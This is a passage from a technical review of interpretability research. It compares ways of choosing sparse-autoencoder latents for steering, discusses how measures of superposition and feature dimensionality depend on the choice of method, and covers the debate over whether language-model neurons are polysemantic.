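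Latents in crowded areas generally needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and between −0.29 and −0.51 in most of the tests on Gemma 2 2B. It was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding didn't predict which of the responsive latents needed larger coefficients. The results cover only refusal, and Khan and colleagues had already removed latents that barely affected the output. So crowding may help researchers guess a starting strength for a promising latent, but there is little evidence that they can use it alone to find such latents.

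Khan and colleagues suggest that crowding helps because steering one latent also moves the representation along its neighbours' directions. For example, adding 5 units of a decoder vector moves the representation 2 units along any neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.4. The neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the overall refusal direction as the neighbours of difficult ones. So the overlap that causes interference when reading a feature can make steering easier. But if the neighbours represent something else, the overlap would cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues didn't measure.

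Duan measured side effects in four language models. One measure was how consistently a latent changed the output across contexts, and the other was how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output. Simple statistics computed before steering predicted both to some extent. The best predictor was crowding in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia-70M it was the decoder vector's direct effect on the logits. Duan then used the predictions to choose new latents, which were better on both measures only in GPT-2 Small. Duan added just 1 unit, so these results may not hold for the much larger additions that change a model's topic.

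### What would reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement about the output score disappears at equal cutoffs. Jørgensen and Hansen used a cutoff of 0.001. At that cutoff, Arad and colleagues also saw fairly modest gains, from 0.293 to 0.373 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.415 at the other. Their largest gain came at a stricter cutoff of 0.1, so a lenient filter can add little even if a strict one helps.

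Choosing latents by activation worked for Jørgensen and Hansen but not for Wu and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two groups summarized activation differently. Wu and colleagues used a latent's highest activation anywhere in a text, so a latent that responds only to the word "baseball" could rank first. Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of tokens on which a latent was active, which favours latents that stay active throughout a discussion of baseball. Such latents may be more likely to represent the topic the model is writing about, and less likely to be word detectors like the one for "primary". Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

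The two studies also chose their concepts differently. Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts that the SAE may not have learned, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 pairs that matched best. An SAE can have good latents for some topics even if its latent for the average topic is bad.

A single latent may also be too small a unit. SAEs often split a concept between several latents, and Liu and colleagues steered with many at once. They ranked latents by how differently they activated on positive and negative examples. In Llama 2 7B, a combination chosen by average activation had a success rate of 59.7% for sentiment, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary difference in means. The ranking was still imperfect, since some sets made up of the top 50 latents and 50 drawn at random from the next 100 beat the original top 100. Adding latents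 with decoder vectors similar to the top ones usually improved results, by up to 4.5 percentage points.

Detection can predict steering when comparing behaviours instead of methods. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat with differences in means on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. This is compatible with AxBench because good separation may show that a behaviour has a fairly consistent direction, but a probe can separate the same behaviour's examples well using a direction that is worse for steering.

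Researchers could settle most of this with an experiment that uses one fixed list of concepts and one set of SAEs. For each concept, they would choose latents by highest activation, by share of active tokens, by output score, and by activation followed by output score. They would steer with the same operation, tune the strength separately for each latent on held-out instructions, and count a concept without a suitable latent as a failure. If the share of active tokens did as well as the output score, the problem in AxBench would have been how it measured activation. If only the output score helped, researchers would need to test a latent's effect before steering with it, however well it detected the concept.

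## Choosing the measure when studying superposition

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. To find out how much a network relies on superposition, a researcher has to count its features and measure how much their directions overlap. Both results depend on how the researcher measures feature activity. This dependence is easiest to see in toy models, where the researcher invents the features and knows how many there are.

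### Feature dimensionality

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a long list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list:

x = Wf

recovered f = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each coefficient in f is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, and the researchers control how often it is zero. The network writes feature i along the column Wᵢ, which can have any length, unlike a feature direction d. The squared length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented.

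To measure how much room each feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its *dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. For vectors of length one, some common arrangements give these values:

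| Arrangement | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|
| At right angles to every other feature | 1 |
| Tetrahedron (4 features in 3 dimensions) | 3/4 |
| Triangle (3 features in 2 dimensions) | 2/3 |
| Opposite directions (2 features in 1 dimension) | 1/2 |
| Pentagon (5 features in 2 dimensions) | 2/5 |

In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered around fractions like these instead of spreading out evenly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. Features in real networks differ in importance and often occur together, which distorts the shapes.

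Leaving out the step that scales Wᵢ to length one in the denominator changes the results. Mohamed Abdessalem Bal left it out when reproducing these experiments in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. In one test, a network had 20 dimensions and 160 features, all active on every input. Bal's version of the formula gave every feature a dedicated dimension, which is impossible because only 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. Bal's version can also give a score of 1 to a feature with almost no length. Bal calls this a blind spot of the measure, but the original formula gives such a feature a score near 0.

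The missing step may also explain what Bal calls a third regime. When each of the 160 features was absent 99% of the time, the features scored about 0.08 on average, below Bal's cutoff of 0.1 for a represented feature, even though their average squared length was 1.40. The original formula multiplies each score by the squared length, which gives about 0.11. That is close to the 0.125 each feature would get if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally, so this looks like ordinary superposition. The rough count also fails here, because adding up the squared lengths gives 224 features when there are only 160.

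Insufficient training can look like superposition too. Bal first trained a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions for 1,500 steps, with each feature absent 99% of the time, and classified 82% of the features as superposed. With 8,000 steps instead, every feature had its own dimension.

### Three directions in a plane

The triangle shows how much the choice of measure affects the reported interference. Take three feature directions at 120 degrees to each other:

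d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. If every active feature has a coefficient of 1, the readings are:

| Active features | Projections onto d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

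With one feature active, the projections onto the other two features' directions are −0.5, but the ReLU turns both values into zero. The projections therefore show substantial interference that doesn't appear in the network's output. With two features active, the projection for each is half its true strength, and the ReLU can't correct this. With all three active, the directions cancel and x is zero, so no measure applied to x can detect any of them.

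A sparse-coding method does better than either reading when two features are active. If activations can't be negative, the sparsest activations that rebuild x are (1, 1, 0), which is correct. But if they can be negative, the method can rebuild x from the third feature alone, with an activation of −1. It would then report the third feature, which is inactive, and miss the two active ones.

A feature's causal effect also depends on which other features are active. If only the second feature is active, removing it doesn't change the first feature's output, which is zero either way. If both are active, removing the second raises the first feature's output from 0.5 to 1.

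The dimensionality is 2/3 in all of these cases because it depends only on the directions. The damage from interference depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then 95% of the inputs with any active feature have only one, and on those inputs the ReLU removes all the interference. If each is active half the time, only 43% of the inputs with any active feature have just one. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain why superposition is more likely when features are sparse. Without the ReLU, interference always causes some error, and a linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

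Dimensionality also ignores the sign of an overlap. Two features in opposite directions each have a dimensionality of 1/2, as do two features in the same direction. A ReLU can separate the opposite pair when only one feature is active, but nothing can separate features that share a direction.

In trained language models too, features can overlap with little effect on the output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies *virtual weights*, which describe the direct effect of one feature on another through the residual stream. Because the stream has too few dimensions to keep every pair of features separate, unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many such weights that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. The paper therefore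 scores each weight by how much it changes the model's output and whether the change helps, rather than by its size.

### Counting features in a trained model

The formula for dimensionality needs a list of the network's features, which nobody has for a real network. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out that the toy analysis covers only one narrow layer, in which the same matrix writes and reads the features. A language model has many layers, and it reads features with different weights from the ones that write them.

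Researchers often count SAE latents instead, but they choose the number of latents before training. An SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on 4,096-dimensional representations, has 16 times as many latents as dimensions whether or not the network uses superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features from a network without superposition, so interpretable latents don't show that the network uses it either.

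The dictionary also affects measurements of overlap. Suppose the baseball direction is at right angles to every other decoder vector, so baseball has a dimensionality of 1. If a wider SAE learns two baseball latents with nearly the same direction, one for news and one for fiction, each has a dimensionality of about 1/2. The network hasn't changed, but it now appears to use more superposition. Merging latents because their directions match isn't always right, since they may never be active together. Some latents may also mainly track the length of x, so they shouldn't automatically count as features.

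The count also depends on the cutoff for calling a feature active. If five latents have activations of 6, 2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on a text, a cutoff of 1 gives two active features and a cutoff of 0.2 gives four. The cutoff for matching latents to concepts can change the count too. When Bal looked for latents matching 83 concepts in GPT-2 Small, one latent was the nearest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. A low cutoff would count that latent as several features. The overlap may come from the SAE, or from basing each concept direction on only 16 prompts.

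Counting opposite directions as separate features can double the number of features. A space with n dimensions has room for n perpendicular axes, and each axis could represent one feature in its positive direction and another in its negative direction, which makes 2n features. This is superposition under Elhage and colleagues' definition, since each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2. Someone who treats each axis as one signed feature, such as temperature running from cold to hot, would count n features and no superposition.

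A count above 2n avoids this ambiguity, provided the features all have different directions. An axis can hold at most two features, one in each direction, so more than 2n features need more than n axes, which can't all be at right angles in n dimensions. For example, one of Bal's toy models represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Even if all 22 formed opposite pairs, they would need 11 axes.

### The dispute over neurons

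Much of the original case for superposition in trained networks came from *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet neuron for cats and cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

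Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. A network with two features and two neurons could write the features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features without any superposition, because the features are at right angles and don't outnumber the dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this kind of rotation as one rival explanation and redundancy from noise in training as another. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

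In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. In a well-known circuit from the vision model InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there in superposition, later neurons should read it from those dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, now reports that nothing reads that combination of neurons.

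Cammarata also retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. If the original neurons had mixed unrelated things because there were too few neurons, a change that added none shouldn't have removed the mixing. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. These results are good evidence against superposition as the main explanation for the original model's uninterpretable neurons, although they rely on human judgements of what counts as interpretable.

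Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a *pole*. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how far down the range of activations one looks. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata describes such cases as related offshoots that grow during training, and warns against treating the 90% as precise.

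The models, the tools for explaining neurons and the unit being counted all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have become. Of these changes, counting poles matters most for studying superposition. A neuron whose positive pole responds to baseball and whose negative pole responds to tax law has two clean poles, but it also represents two unrelated features in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues would call superposition. Cammarata's figure doesn't show how many neurons are like this.

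In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute to the output instead of by the texts that activate them. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

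One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John", but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't include the name. The neuron has this effect when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Someone who read only the vector's positive direction would get the neuron's role wrong.

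A neuron can add its vector in one text and the reverse in another, and the two can mean different things without counting as a mixture, because the result only concerns meanings that occur "at once". The inputs still matter when the neuron is used as a detector, since a high reading could come from either the hacking tool or the Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

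### How many neurons a model needs

Other work in the dispute measures how many neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents when used to trace how a model computes its output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small groups of neurons, called *experts*. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

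Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, while some were polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy. This test was fairly easy because it compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is like telling baseball articles from random web pages.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured the same kind of sparsity in 23 open models. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and found how many neurons each model had to keep per token:

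| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270M parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27B parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Larger models look sparser when measured by the share of neurons kept, but less sparse when measured by the number kept. The share also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that handled each token, but left the expert that processes every token untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

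Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to the model from Goodfire's study, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

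In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is reasonable, since neurons in BERT had a coherent theme within each dataset, but the theme changed from one dataset to another.

None of these neuron counts measures superposition directly. A network could use few neurons per token and still have each neuron represent several unrelated features, provided the features rarely occur together, which is when superposition is most likely in the toy models.

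### An audit with known features

Bal's audit tested whether an SAE that learns a feature's direction also detects the feature. It used the toy model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions and had dropped 10 less important ones. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's representations, one keeping 4 latents active and a deliberately worse one keeping 13. Bal matched each feature to the latent whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it, and counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

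For the causal test, Bal used inputs with only one active feature and removed the matched latent's contribution. The score was the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. Bal later retrained and retested both SAEs with stricter controls on randomness:

| | 4 active latents | 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matched latent never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
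| Second run: recovered by cosine | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: recovered but never active | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Second run: median causal score | 134 | 68 |

According to the abstract, up to 77% of features that passed the cosine test failed the causal one. That figure comes from the first run, where 17 of 22 failed, but the 22 include matches below the cutoff. In the second run, 17% of the recovered features in the worse SAE failed the causal test, or 21% (4 of 19) on a different computer.

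The results for the worse SAE also varied widely between runs. On average, 11% of features passed the cosine test in the original experiments and 82% in the second run. Bal attributes the changes to training converging to different weights, but such a large difference makes it hard to know what is typical of such an SAE.

The better SAE's results are more informative. Its two failures are the cases from the earlier comparison of measures, in which two opposite features shared a latent that detected only one of them. All three failures in the worse SAE's second run had the same cause. A latent with signed activations could in principle detect both features.

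The audit tested features one at a time, so it didn't measure interference between active features, which is the main drawback of superposition. It also covered only 22 features, with one training run per SAE in the second test. It shows that a feature can have a cosine match and still go completely undetected, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Claims that depend on the measure

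| Claim about superposition | Measure that supports it | Measure that can contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features always interfere | Projection | Output after a ReLU, when one feature is active |
| A model has more features than dimensions | Number of SAE latents | Number of distinct features after merging duplicates and opposites |
| Neurons mix unrelated concepts | Texts that activate the neuron | What the neuron adds to the output |
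| An SAE has recovered a feature | Cosine with the decoder vector | Whether the latent is active when the feature is present |

The claim that networks *can* represent more features than they have dimensions is much safer. In Bal's toy model, it holds when features are measured by squared length, whether or not opposite features count separately. The better SAE had a latent along each of the 22 directions, and removing or adding those latents changed the right outputs. The finding that sparse features favour superposition also doesn't depend on a particular dictionary, since Elhage and colleagues set the sparsity themselves and observed the weights directly.

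The case for superposition in language models is stronger for the residual stream than for neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that compression is much more necessary in the stream. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into parts yielded fewer active parts than neurons.

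Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If more than 8,192 of them write features in different directions, some pairs of those directions must be neither opposite nor at right angles. So if Cammarata is right that most neurons have clean, separate jobs, superposition in the residual stream is more likely. This argument would fail if many neurons wrote the same few thousand features. Researchers could test for that by comparing the neurons' output vectors and the effects of removing them.
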